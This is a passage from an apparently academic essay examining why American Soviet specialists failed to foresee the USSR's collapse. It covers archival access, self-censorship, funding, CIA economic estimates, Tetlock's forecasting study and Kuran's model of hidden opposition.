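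Researchers admitted to the Soviet Union were not guaranteed access to documents. Archives for the years after 1917 stayed closed throughout, as did many older collections. In 1958–59, one of the six Americans who asked for archival material got it. Six of ten did in 1960–61, and none did in 1961–62. In June 1975 the Ministry promised to honour 27 requests in whole or in part, refused six and left four undecided, but IREX officials doubted that the next group would do much better than earlier ones.

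The restriction most relevant to 1991 was geographical. The Ministry placed 295 of the first 300 American participants in Moscow or Leningrad, far from the republics whose departure ended the Soviet Union. But the Americans had mostly asked for those cities, as all fifty nominees did in 1961–62 and 46 of fifty did in 1974–75. The two cities had the best libraries and probably the best professors, and some applicants may have thought it pointless to ask for anywhere else. The records don't show which motive led applicants to choose them. The Ministry was plainly responsible in at least one case. In August 1975, a scholar who studied nationalism in Galicia, in western Ukraine, arrived to find that he would be living in Leningrad, although the Ministry had promised him Lvov.

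### Signs of caution

In June 1975 IREX wrote to the young scholars whom Moscow had accepted for the coming year. Some had not got the placement or the archives they wanted, and IREX acknowledged that politics had decided a few of the placements. It urged the students concerned to weigh this against what they could still gain, "even under what may be unsatisfactory conditions". IREX did not ask anyone to change a conclusion, and its advice was sensible for someone with one chance of a year in the country. But the advice also taught future specialists, at the start of their careers, to take what Moscow offered.

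There is less evidence about how access affected scholars' conclusions. In 1971–72 the Soviet authorities for the first time turned down some scholars because their published work contained "unacceptable interpretations". After that, an American who hoped to return had a concrete reason to be careful in print. Byrnes believed that some timid colleagues stayed away from protests over Soviet dissidents and from conferences on subjects Moscow disliked. He added that "some may even censor themselves", but he didn't name anyone.

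The clearest admission concerns the Kennan Institute, a centre for Russian studies in Washington that the diplomat George F. Kennan helped to found in the 1970s. In *Navigating Russian Research Through Volatile Times*, Starr (2024), who worked there until the end of 1979, recalls that the institute avoided giving a platform to hawks such as Paul Nitze and Richard Pipes because it feared that the Soviets would immediately end all contact. He calls this "a form of self-censorship". This is one man's recollection some 45 years later, and he also gives a second motive, which is that Kennan was a leading dove and wanted to stay out of the dispute between hawks and doves. That dispute was about arms control, not about whether the Soviet Union would last. The example therefore shows that fear of losing access could affect who got to speak in Washington, but not that anyone suppressed a forecast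 of collapse.

Byrnes says that scholars who went to the Soviet Union generally returned more critical of its system, which counts against the idea that dependence on Moscow made them indulgent. Hester (2016), in *Cultural Ambassadors*, read the reports that participants wrote for the exchange organisers after coming home, and found that their belief in American superiority held steady from 1958 to 1991. Those reports were fairly confidential, so they are better evidence of what participants thought than of what they were willing to publish. But people could dislike the Soviet system and still expect it to last, as most conservatives did.

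### A survey of China scholars

Self-censorship leaves few records, so one way to study it is to ask people in a similar position today. In 2018 two American political scientists surveyed social scientists who study China from outside the mainland. They emailed 1,967 people in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong, and 562 (28.6 percent) completed the survey.

Direct interference was uncommon over the previous ten years. Five percent of respondents had had trouble getting a visa, and 2 percent believed that China had banned them. The authorities had called in 9 percent for questioning. Trouble with archives was more common. Of those who used them, 26 percent had been refused at least once, and among historians the figure was 41 percent.

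Far more people had adjusted their work. Almost half had described a project in different words while in China, 24 percent had moved a project away from its most sensitive aspects, and 15.5 percent had abandoned one. That last figure is three times the share who had had trouble with a visa, but it covers whole careers, while the visa figure covers only a decade. About 70 percent agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field.

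Respondents meant different things by self-censorship. Many were protecting Chinese colleagues and interviewees, who ran much greater risks than they did. Others meant staying out of the newspapers. Respondents who discussed changing a finding to please Beijing all considered it wrong, and some thought that forbidden subjects attracted researchers because there was evidently something to hide. When asked what strongly affected their research and publications, 20 percent named political pressure from China, 35 percent named funding, and 41 percent named the demands of tenure and promotion.

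The survey makes it more believable that a few refusals in Soviet studies changed the choices of many more people, which fits the list of subjects for which no American applied. The survey gives no estimate of how many Sovietologists censored themselves. The Soviet Union of the 1960s was harder to enter than China in 2018, and an American barred from it could not turn to the internet for material. The survey also relies on what people will admit, and it probably missed some who had left the field because they could not get in. If the comparison holds, dependence on access affected what scholars studied and how they talked about it more than what they concluded.

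### Evidence that needed no Soviet permission

Sovietologists knew they were short of evidence and looked for substitutes. The largest such effort was Harvard's Refugee Interview Project, which began in 1950 and cost the Air Force almost $1 million. Researchers went to Germany and interviewed Soviet citizens who had not gone home after the war. The interviews led to about a dozen specialised books and two widely read summaries.

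The refugees were an unusual group, since many had fled or deserted and a large share came from the western regions that the German army had occupied. Harvard still found broad support for the Soviet state among them, which is striking because their backgrounds ought to have made them more hostile to it than the average citizen. A more lasting weakness was that most of what they knew stopped in the 1940s. Engerman said at the Wilson Center that the project nevertheless influenced the study of Soviet politics long afterwards.

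The German army had also carried off Communist Party files from the city of Smolensk, which ended up in American hands. Merle Fainsod got exclusive use of them in the mid-1950s, and he reported in a 1958 book that central controls that looked all-inclusive on paper were far less thorough in practice. According to *Knowing the Enemy*, Engerman's essay for the Social Science Research Council, the files then lay largely unused until the late 1970s. Soviet secrecy cannot explain why scholars neglected such detailed records from inside the ruling party, since the files were in the United States.

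Other sources were open to anyone who read Russian, and from the 1950s a weekly digest translated and indexed Soviet newspaper articles for those who did not. But American postal inspectors sometimes stopped the newspapers themselves, and universities had to lobby for their copies of *Pravda*.

The field was slow to trust émigrés, who knew the country best. In ChinaTalk's *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, Engerman repeats a story that the historian Nicholas Riasanovsky told about arriving at Berkeley in 1955. The head of department told him he had voted against the appointment because Russians could not be objective about their own history. Two Polish émigrés, Pipes and Brzezinski, did rise quickly, and both later wrote about revolution or disintegration as real possibilities. Two people prove very little, but the field was short of first-hand knowledge and turned some of it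 away because it distrusted émigrés.

### Who paid for the field

Private foundations provided most of the early outside money. The Rockefeller Foundation supported Columbia's Russian Institute, which opened in 1946, and the Carnegie Corporation paid to start Harvard's Russian Research Center in 1948. The Ford Foundation launched the academic exchanges and spent almost $300 million on international studies of every kind between 1952 and 1969. The Air Force, the Navy, the State Department and the CIA all contracted with Sovietologists for research and advice, and one Columbia scholar held security clearances from nine agencies.

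After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for language teaching and regional studies on many campuses. Engerman told ChinaTalk that government research money had until then gone almost entirely to Harvard and Columbia, and that the new funds let universities such as Berkeley, Indiana and Michigan catch up.

Universities still paid most of the costs. Byrnes cites an analysis that put their share of the cost of all foreign area studies at about 80 percent in 1971, and says that government supplied less than 13 percent of the money for the major Russian and East European programmes up to 1969. These shares probably understate the influence of outside funders. Ford's money came early, when universities were deciding which programmes to start, and a grant that creates a professorship can shape a field more than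 the decades of salary that follow.

The CIA played a narrower part than is often assumed. It consulted scholars and based its estimates of the Soviet economy on methods developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded by the Air Force. The exchange programme kept its distance from the agency. The Committee took no intelligence money, although *Pravda* still accused it of working for the CIA. It also made each participant sign a pledge to do nothing except study, because a single spy could have ended the exchanges for everyone.

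The Ford Foundation changed its priorities in the late 1960s, and its grants for international studies fell from $48 million to $6 million in two years. Some scholars then persuaded the Defense Department to pay for a National Council for Soviet and East European Research. A board of academics chose the projects, which ranged from literature to economics. Even so, one scholar wanted the grants to be generous, to make up for the "psychic cost" of working for the Pentagon.

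### Money, topics and conclusions

The American funders of the exchanges had surprisingly little influence over which subjects scholars studied. Members of Congress complained that the Soviets sent scientists to American laboratories while the United States sent historians to Soviet libraries. The State Department then asked that half of the American participants be scientists, but the Committee refused. In the early 1970s the department pressed for more work on contemporary affairs, again without much success. Only one American participant in six was a social scientist. Engerman concludes in his SSRC essay that the sponsors wanted to understand the Politburo but ended up paying for experts on Pushkin. He considers the Soviet government the most powerful outside influence on the exchanges.

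Money had more effect on method. The Harvard interviews used behavioural science, a blend of sociology, anthropology and social psychology that was popular with foundations and parts of the military after the war. Its leading theorist at Harvard, Talcott Parsons, wanted to know what holds a modern society together. Scholars of Soviet politics adopted the same approach. According to Engerman's interview with Inside Higher Ed, Hough himself complained in 1966 that the field had replaced a theory of politics with a "theory of society". Funders backed a method whose main purpose was to explain stability, though they did not ask anyone to find that the Soviet Union was stable. This is the most plausible way that money contributed to the mistake of 1991, but scholars would probably have brought the method into Soviet studies without the funders' help because it was fashionable in academia.

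There is good evidence that sponsors did not dictate conclusions. Some Air Force officers wanted the refugee interviews to help them choose bombing targets, but Harvard produced sociological research instead. The Army held the Smolensk files before Fainsod saw them, yet critics of the totalitarian model drew one of their best arguments from his book. President Eisenhower distrusted the economic estimates that the Air Force had first funded, because he could not believe that central planning would outperform a market. Engerman calls the specialists of the early 1950s "a moderating force" when American rhetoric was most confrontational.

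This evidence covers the early 1950s better than later years. A few officials were then willing to pay for general scholarship, but not for long. In 1953 senators attacked the Harvard project, one of them calling it "insane", and the Air Force closed the institute that had commissioned it. The senators objected that the work was useless, so researchers seeking the next contract had reason to make their work more relevant, whatever they found. Engerman says that agencies did narrow their idea of relevance in the 1960s.

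The older scholars were sure that money made no difference. Engerman read thousands of documents and found none in which a scholar objected in principle to government work. The younger generation found the older scholars' confidence hard to believe. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody compared funded and unfunded studies of the same question, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.

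### Testing the two explanations

If lack of access caused the mistake, people with better access should have done better. The Soviet leaders had the best access of all, with the archives, the secret police and the right to go anywhere, yet they did not foresee the Soviet collapse. This test is imperfect because the files themselves were unreliable. Officials manipulated the figures they reported, and Engerman warned on ChinaTalk that the archives opened after 1991 were part of the problem as well. The leaders also had strong reasons not to imagine their own removal. The test does, however, rule out the idea that Western scholars would have found the answer in a Moscow archive.

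The outsiders who did well support the same conclusion. Todd, Levin and Moynihan all worked from a distance with publicly available material. Their success is weaker evidence against the idea that scholars kept quiet to protect their visas. If that idea were right, we would expect the three to do well, since none of them needed Moscow's permission to do his work. But we would also expect others who had no wish to please Moscow to do well, and most did not. Odom and Kirkpatrick, for example, expected the system to last.

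Access also improved greatly between 1960 and the late 1980s, when glasnost allowed Soviet newspapers to publish information that no archive would have released before. If lack of information had been the main problem, forecasts should have improved quickly. Some specialists did revise their views, but others, such as Hough, were still forecasting continuity in 1990. Perhaps five years was too little time for specialists to give up assumptions they had been trained in for thirty years.

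The best way to examine the effect of funding is to compare countries. British specialists did not depend on the Ford Foundation or the Pentagon in the way Americans did, and the British Council, a public body, ran their exchanges. Yet British specialists also failed to foresee the Soviet collapse, as Stephen White conceded about his own colleagues. This counts against any explanation that depends on particular American funders. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of access, because the British had to apply to the same Soviet ministry as the Americans, and it at first confined them to Moscow and Leningrad too. The British were also not an independent sample, since they read the same books as the Americans and argued about the same models.

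The history of American Soviet studies is also evidence against the idea that funding kept specialists from foreseeing the Soviet collapse. The specialists of the 1950s worked closely with the government, and many of the Vietnam generation wanted nothing to do with it, yet both groups expected the Soviet Union to survive.

Limited access is more likely than funding to have contributed to the field's blind spots, mainly by reducing the number of people who worked on the right subjects. Byrnes warned of this in 1976. He expected American research on the Communist Party, the economy and dissent to remain good, but thought more people would have done it if they could have worked in the Soviet Union. He also feared that the imbalance might become permanent, because professors train students in their own specialities. Limited access is most likely to have mattered for research on the non-Russian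 republics, though the language barrier also kept scholars away. Starr says that the Kennan Institute largely ignored the republics in its first decade, despite evidence of unrest. At Harvard, the historian Michael Karpovich supervised eight dissertations on the Soviet nationalities, but only one, by Pipes, became a book.

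## Two numerical checks on the Soviet specialists

Numbers leave less room for argument than what a scholar meant by "stability" or "crisis" in an old book or article. From the 1950s the CIA estimated the size and growth rate of the Soviet economy, and these estimates help to show whether specialists recognised the country's decline. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to assign probabilities to possible Soviet futures, and their answers show what some of them expected next.

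### How the CIA measured growth

The Soviet government published few figures for its whole economy, and the CIA did not trust them, so the agency compiled its own national accounts. These are tables that add up a country's gross national product (GNP), the value of what it produces in a year. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, by the former CIA economist Noren, describes how analysts pieced the accounts together from Soviet handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. They built on earlier work by Abram Bergson, later at Harvard, and his colleagues.

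The analysts first tried to measure growth by adjusting total spending for price changes. This mostly failed, so they estimated how fast output was growing in each sector and averaged the rates, weighting each by the sector's share of the economy. Suppose industry makes up 40 percent of the economy and grows by 6 percent, farming makes up 25 percent and grows by 1 percent, and everything else makes up 35 percent and grows by 4 percent. Total growth is then (0.40 × 6) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.35 × 4), or about 4 percent.

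The weights were a problem because Soviet officials set prices that often had little to do with costs. A sector with high official prices looked larger than it was. The CIA tried to correct for this by valuing output at the cost of the labour, capital and other resources that went into it. Vladimir Treml of Duke University and his colleagues helped by using the parts that Moscow had published to reconstruct Soviet input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others.

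By the mid-1960s this work showed a clear slowdown. The agency found that industrial growth had fallen from 8.6 percent a year in 1956–59 to 6.7 percent in 1960–63. Official Soviet figures were about two percentage points higher. Farm output per person was lower in 1965 than in 1958.

### Why roubles and dollars gave different answers

To compare the Soviet economy with the American one, analysts had to value both in the same currency. The official exchange rate did not reflect what a rouble could buy, so they worked out separate rouble-dollar price ratios for machinery, construction, consumer goods and other categories. Sometimes they bought Soviet products and asked American manufacturers of similar goods to appraise them.

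Even perfect price ratios would have produced more than one answer. Suppose each country makes only steel and refrigerators. In the United States, a unit of steel and a refrigerator cost $100 each. In the Soviet Union, the steel costs 100 roubles and the refrigerator costs 400.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet output as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of steel | 80 | 100 | 80% |
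| Refrigerators | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Total value in dollars | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Total value in roubles | 16,000 | 50,000 | 32% |

The Soviet economy was half the size of the American one when measured in dollars and less than a third when measured in roubles. Both figures are correct, but they weight goods differently. The Soviet Union made a lot of steel and few refrigerators, which were expensive there. Rouble prices therefore give great weight to the refrigerators it lacked, while dollar prices give more weight to its steel. In general, a country's economy looks larger when economists value its output at the other country's prices, because each country tends to produce more of what is cheap at home.

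The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product. Here it is √(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.40, or 40 percent. An ordinary average would give 41 percent, but that figure changes if the American economy is measured against the Soviet one instead. The American economy is 2 times as large as the Soviet one in dollars and 3.125 times as large in roubles. The ordinary average of those ratios is about 2.56, which makes the Soviet economy 39 percent of the American one. Their geometric mean is 2.5, so that method gives 40 percent either way.

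The real gap was wider than in the example. For 1955 the CIA put Soviet GNP at 53.4 percent of American GNP in dollar prices and 26.8 percent in rouble prices, with a geometric mean of 37.8 percent. Noren explains that the dollar figure roughly compares how well the two countries could have produced the Soviet mix of goods, and the rouble figure how well they could have produced the American mix. The mean measures neither, and a committee that reviewed the CIA's work for Congress objected that it had no real meaning. Dikhanov, an economist at the World Bank, argued that this choice of prices may affect such comparisons considerably more than errors in the underlying data.

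So anyone who claimed that the CIA had exaggerated the size of the Soviet economy had to explain which comparison they had in mind.

### Moynihan's charge

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had warned in 1979 that the Soviet Union might collapse, became the CIA's most prominent critic in 1990 and 1991. He wrote that the agency had misinformed presidents for thirty years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy, and had put the economy at about three times its actual size. He said the agency "kept reporting that the economy was soaring", and he wanted to abolish the CIA. Newspapers repeated his charge as fact.

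In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), the historian Marc Trachtenberg compared Moynihan's account with the CIA's reports. Moynihan was right about the late 1950s. CIA director Allen Dulles warned in 1959 that the United States' lead would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 percent a year.

That view did not last. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had dropped from 6–10 percent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to brief America's allies, and *The New York Times* put the story on its front page. Bad harvests explained much of the fall, and growth partly recovered but stayed below its 1950s rate. In 1966 Bergson called the slowdown a "very familiar fact".

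The CIA also stopped reporting that the Soviet Union was catching up. It put Soviet GNP at about 48 percent of American GNP in 1961 and 51 percent in 1969. In 1984 it estimated that the ratio had fallen from 58 percent in 1975 to 55 percent. These figures contradict Moynihan's claim about a soaring economy. His own 1979 article used growth data much like the CIA's, and Trachtenberg thinks Moynihan may have got the data from the agency.

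His claim about size is harder to dismiss. A threefold exaggeration would put the true ratio at about 18 percent instead of 55. The CIA described its figures as an upper limit because it could not fully adjust for the poor quality of Soviet goods or the trouble consumers had finding them. Noren thinks realistic adjustments would lower a ratio of 50 percent to no less than 40. Charles Wolf of RAND, commenting on Noren's work, put it at 30 percent at most. By Wolf's figure, the CIA overstated the Soviet economy by at least two-thirds, which is a serious error but well short of threefold.

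The economist Angus Maddison, an authority on measuring national income, defended the CIA in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998). He saw considerable merit in its work, particularly on growth rates, and thought much of the criticism had been too harsh. But according to Trachtenberg, Maddison later estimated that Soviet output had peaked at about 45 percent of American output around 1975, compared with the CIA's estimate of 58 percent.

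Some economists who had left the Soviet Union, among them Igor Birman, took a much darker view of its economy. The historian Martin Malia, who admired Birman, complained that Western economists had dismissed the émigrés out of hand. Birman said in 1985 that people had begun talking about Soviet economic problems only in 1981 or 1982, but they had begun almost two decades earlier. The émigrés may still have been closer than the CIA to the truth about how poor the country was. The RAND economist Abraham Becker, who generally defended the agency, agreed that American analysts had paid them too little attention.

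### What the economists understood

By the late 1960s many economists thought the slowdown would be hard to reverse. The CIA had at first blamed military spending, which Soviet leaders could have cut. By 1970 its analysts had dropped this explanation. They estimated that the military's share of GNP had fallen from about 15 percent during the Korean War to about 9 percent in 1960–61 and had then stayed near that level, so the economy had grown fastest when that share was highest.

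In 1961 Bergson was cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth, because the government could order as much investment as it liked. He then saw that investment alone could not keep growth high. In one example Noren gives of the kind of formula the CIA used, 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.75 percent, and 1 percent more capital by 0.25 percent.

Suppose the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and nobody finds a more efficient way to work. Labour then contributes 0.75 percentage points of growth. If the government wants 4 percent growth, capital must contribute the other 3.25 points, so the stock of machines and buildings must grow by 13 percent a year. Capital can grow faster than output only if the government keeps putting a larger share of output into investment. That leaves less and less for consumers and the army, so the policy cannot continue for long.

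The solution was higher productivity, but productivity growth was slowing too. A CIA paper of 1967 estimated that the growth of output per unit of labour and capital combined had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 percent in the early 1960s. Ten years later the agency reported that this growth had turned negative in the early 1970s. Economists argued that the Soviet Union had already copied the simpler foreign technologies and that central planners could not manage such a complicated economy. Gregory Grossman of Berkeley had written in 1962 that the lack of a market was increasingly holding the country back.

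The CIA's forecasts of Soviet growth were accurate by its own estimates. In 1954 it projected growth of 4.2 to 5.2 percent a year up to 1975, and it later put the actual figure at 5.1 percent. The test is partly circular, because the agency compared its forecasts with its own estimates. If it overstated growth in both, the comparison would not show the error. Wolf thought the CIA had overstated growth by at least a couple of percentage points a year, in which case the 2 percent it projected for the 1980s would have meant no growth.

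The direction of the trend is better supported, because Soviet leaders described it too. In 1965 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin admitted that productivity was growing more slowly than before. In December 1972 an industrial official, after hearing Leonid Brezhnev discuss the economy, complained aloud that the speeches got "nicer and nicer" while things got "worse and worse".

The CIA did worse on some narrower questions. In 1977 it predicted that Soviet oil production would peak no later than the early 1980s, at between 550 and 600 million tonnes a year, and then fall sharply. Production reached 624 million tonnes in 1987. The agency had seen real problems in the oilfields but underestimated the reserves and Moscow's willingness to invest heavily in Siberia.

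The CIA also had trouble estimating Soviet military spending. In 1976 it raised its estimate for 1970 from 29 billion roubles to between 40 and 50 billion. Nearly all of the change came from new information about prices. The armed forces were no larger than analysts had thought, but they cost much more. Military purchases levelled off after 1975, but the CIA went on reporting rapid growth in spending for several years and did not announce the slowdown until 1983. Noren says that senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department resisted the new figures, which arrived during President Reagan's military build-up.

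### One community of economists

The broad agreement between the CIA and academic economists is weaker evidence than it might seem. Trachtenberg describes them as members of one intellectual community. The agency borrowed methods and data from academics and discussed its forecasts with them.

One advantage of the arrangement was that any economist could look for mistakes in the CIA's published work. According to the agency's review of its own record, its analysts published 86 unclassified papers on the Soviet economy through a committee of Congress between 1962 and 1987, in addition to its annual public reports. But most of the people qualified to check the work had trained in the same methods, so they were more likely to catch errors in the weights than in the assumptions.

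Wolf thought the whole group was too optimistic about whether a planned economy could work. He said the analysts should have given more attention to economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who thought socialist economies were bound to fail. He also thought they should have looked at what the political system was doing to morale and the willingness to work, which few of them did. The CIA, for example, gave little attention to worsening health, which Feshbach studied.

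Soviet opinion was not a fully independent check either. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, trusted the CIA's figures more than Soviet statistics. An official in the Soviet planning agency said he had learned mainly from Western studies how inefficient the planning system was.

In *Reluctant Cold Warriors*, the economist Vladimir Kontorovich (2019) accuses his academic colleagues of a different failure. He surveyed scholarship on the Soviet economy from 1948 to 1991 and found little attention to the military sector, which he considers the dominant and most successful part of that economy. The neglect is odd because the United States had built up the field to help it compete with the Soviet Union.

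Kontorovich rejects the obvious explanation, secrecy. There was enough information to study the subject, and political scientists, think-tank staff and British scholars did so. Academic economists did not complain that secrecy was stopping them, and they sometimes gave peaceful explanations for policies whose military purpose Soviet sources had openly described.

Kontorovich blames academic incentives. Specialists on the Soviet economy were on the margins of economics and wanted recognition from the rest of the profession. Other economists were interested in the Soviet Union as an example of socialism, and weapons production seemed to have little to do with that. A scholar who stressed weapons production also risked looking like a promoter of the Cold War.

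Kontorovich has overstated the field's failures before. Trachtenberg shows that he was wrong to claim in 2001 that Western specialists had failed to notice the continued decline in Soviet growth. His argument about the military sector rests on a more systematic reading of the literature. It agrees with the exchange records in that few Americans asked Moscow for permission to study sensitive subjects, and few academic economists chose to study the military even when they did not need permission.

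It is less clear that this neglect hid the coming collapse. The CIA did study Soviet military spending at great length and was no better at foreseeing it. Economists also disagree about how much the spending slowed growth.

### Forecasts that Tetlock could score

A growth estimate does not show what its author expects to happen to the government. Tetlock asked experts directly for forecasts on many countries over almost twenty years, and he reported the results in a 2005 book. Researchers have since used scored forecasts for AI as well.

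The economist Jason Collins summarises the method in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Ratings of 6, 3 and 1 therefore meant probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

This prevented experts from using vague words to avoid being proved wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that a forecaster's "might happen" could mean a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, depending on the context. Much of what specialists wrote about the Soviet future was this vague.

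In 1988 Tetlock asked Soviet specialists from universities, think tanks and government about the Communist Party's hold on power over the next five years. *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999) reports that almost as many expected the party to be firmly in power in 1993 as did not, but the party lost power in 1991.

This is a poor result, though better than the story that nobody expected serious change would suggest. It also covers only one event. If a hundred specialists read the same books and make the same forecast, they will be right or wrong together, so their answers should not be counted as a hundred separate tests. Tetlock therefore combined the Soviet question with others, including whether Quebec would leave Canada and how white rule in South Africa would end.

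Across these questions, experts did only slightly better than chance, and their overconfidence was the larger problem. When they were at least 80 percent confident in an outcome, they were right 45 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking one of three outcomes at random.

A standard scoring rule shows how much it hurt the forecasts. The rule takes the difference between each outcome's stated probability and 1 if the outcome occurred, or 0 if it did not, then squares the three differences and adds them. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and gives each outcome a third always scores 0.67. An expert who gives one outcome 80 percent and the others 10 percent each scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong. If that expert is right 45 percent of the time, the average score is about 0.83, worse than that of the person who knows nothing.

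### How experts explained their misses

Few of the experts who had been wrong concluded that their view of the country was mistaken. Two of their usual defences, according to *Forecasting Tournaments*, were that the predicted outcome had almost happened and that it would still happen later.

Soviet specialists who had expected the party to keep power tended to use the first defence. They were more likely than their colleagues to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, and that more determined and more sober plotters might have saved the regime. Others used a third defence, saying that they had made the right mistake because overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it.

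These arguments have some merit. Chance did matter in 1991, as Kramer stresses, and a government may be wise to prepare for a stronger enemy than it really has. But experts applied the arguments unevenly. Tetlock found that those whose forecasts had come true seldom said that they had almost been wrong. If the coup was a close call, the people who expected the party to lose power were lucky, and they should have become less confident too. Experts cannot learn much from their forecasts if they attribute only their failures to luck.

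Experts' accuracy had more to do with how they thought than with who they were. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain the world through one big idea, while foxes draw on many and are quicker to doubt them. Foxes gave more realistic probabilities and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own subject, perhaps because they knew enough to fit almost any fact into their theory.

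Among Tetlock's experts, a doctorate, long experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did being on the left or the right. This is further evidence against blaming the Soviet specialists' mistake mainly on their politics, as Lipset and Bence partly do, or on a shortage of secret information. The evidence is indirect because most of Tetlock's experts did not study the Soviet Union.

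Foxes would not necessarily have foreseen the collapse. Simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue did better on average than either group, yet they would have missed the collapse too. A way of thinking that improves ordinary forecasts may therefore help little in predicting rare breaks from a trend.

### From decline to collapse

In July 1984 the CIA published a major paper on what the slowdown would mean for Soviet policy. The agency expected growth of 2 percent a year or less. It also thought it unlikely that by 1990 the slowdown would lead to widespread unrest or significant liberalisation, or bring in leaders with very different aims abroad. Gorbachev came to power eight months later. Noren concedes that most of the paper's predictions were wrong.

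The agency's defenders point to other documents. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that the CIA did predict the collapse, and quotes an estimate from the Gorbachev years in which analysts blamed the country's problems on its repressive political system. But the analysts still assumed that the regime would survive. They expected its efforts to deal with those problems to dominate Soviet affairs for the rest of the 1980s "and well beyond".

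Admiral Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA in the late 1970s, wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had concluded that "eventually something had to give". Yet he had told Congress in 1979 that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources until "something has to give". In 1979 he was talking about policy. He thought that a new Politburo might accept more radical reforms by the mid-1980s, which was a good forecast, but he did not say that the reforms might destroy the state. Trachtenberg nevertheless treats the two statements as a plain contradiction and as proof that the 1991 admission was misleading.

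A few economists came closer. In 1966 three analysts wrote that even modest reforms might go well beyond what the reformers intended, and that change could come quickly and affect all of society. They already linked economic decline to a loss of control, but their argument did not become the basis for a forecast.

Slow growth alone would not have justified a forecast of collapse. Many countries stagnate for decades without breaking up, and the CIA's figures showed the Soviet economy still growing. To see collapse as a serious possibility, someone had to combine the economists' work with what others knew about the party, public opinion and the republics. Noren calls the difficulty of working across disciplines one of the main lessons of his career, and says it contributed to the analysts' reluctance to believe that economic conditions could transform how the country was governed.

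Specialists therefore measured the decline fairly well, especially its direction, but few asked whether the state might end. Better figures would have helped them estimate the size of the economy and the cost of the army. They would probably not have changed many minds about the state's survival, because most specialists took it for granted when they interpreted the figures they had.

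## Models of how expert groups miss things

The organisation of Soviet studies explains its failure only if a better organised field could have done better. The economist Timur Kuran gives the strongest reason to think it could not. He argues that people under a repressive government hide their real opinions, so nobody can tell how close the government is to falling, however good their training or sources.

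Kuran presented the theory in March 1988, before the revolutions in Eastern Europe. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) starts from three earlier revolutions that surprised almost everyone: the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, but sixteen months later he left Iran for good. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Few people had more reason than Khomeini to judge Iranian opinion correctly, so lack of interest cannot explain his mistake.

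### Hidden opposition

Preference falsification is Kuran's term for hiding one's real opinion under social or political pressure. In his model, a person deciding which side to support in public weighs the rewards and punishments for supporting each side against the discomfort of lying. The person ignores how the choice affects the country, because one voice hardly changes the outcome.

Let x be how strongly someone privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of the population they expect to oppose the government openly. They join the opposition when

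F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F is what the person gains from other people by backing the opposition, and f is what they gain by backing the government. Each rises with the number of people on its side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer the person's public position is to their private one. As S grows, the left side of the formula rises and the right side falls, until the person switches. The value of S at which this happens is the person's threshold. People who hate the government have lower thresholds than people who like it.

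Kuran's best-known illustration comes from *Now Out of Never*, his 1991 article on Eastern Europe. It involves ten people with thresholds expressed as percentages of the population. The top two rows of this table show his example, and the others are variations on it.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Average threshold | Final open opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
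| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 20% |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 18 | 10% |

In the top row, the person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, which makes open opposition 10 percent. Nobody else will join until it reaches 20 percent, so it stays there. If one person's threshold drops from 20 to 10, that person joins and brings opposition to 20 percent. That is enough for the next person, who brings it to 30 percent, and so on up to 90 percent, when only the person with a threshold of 100 still supports the government.

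Before the change, an observer sees one open opponent and nine apparent supporters. The cause of the change could be as small as one person's humiliating visit to a government office. Even an observer who knew about the visit could not tell whether it mattered, because that depends on everyone else's threshold. In the third row of the table, the same change adds only one more opponent. Average discontent doesn't predict the outcome either, since the people in the bottom row are far more ready to rebel than those in the second row, but none of them is willing to be the second opponent.

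A confidential opinion poll would be of limited help in predicting a revolution. People who lie to their neighbours may also lie to a pollster. Honest answers would show how many people disliked the government, but each person's threshold for opposing it openly also depends on how much they expect to suffer for it. After a revolution, people speak freely, and historians find so many grievances that the outcome looks inevitable.

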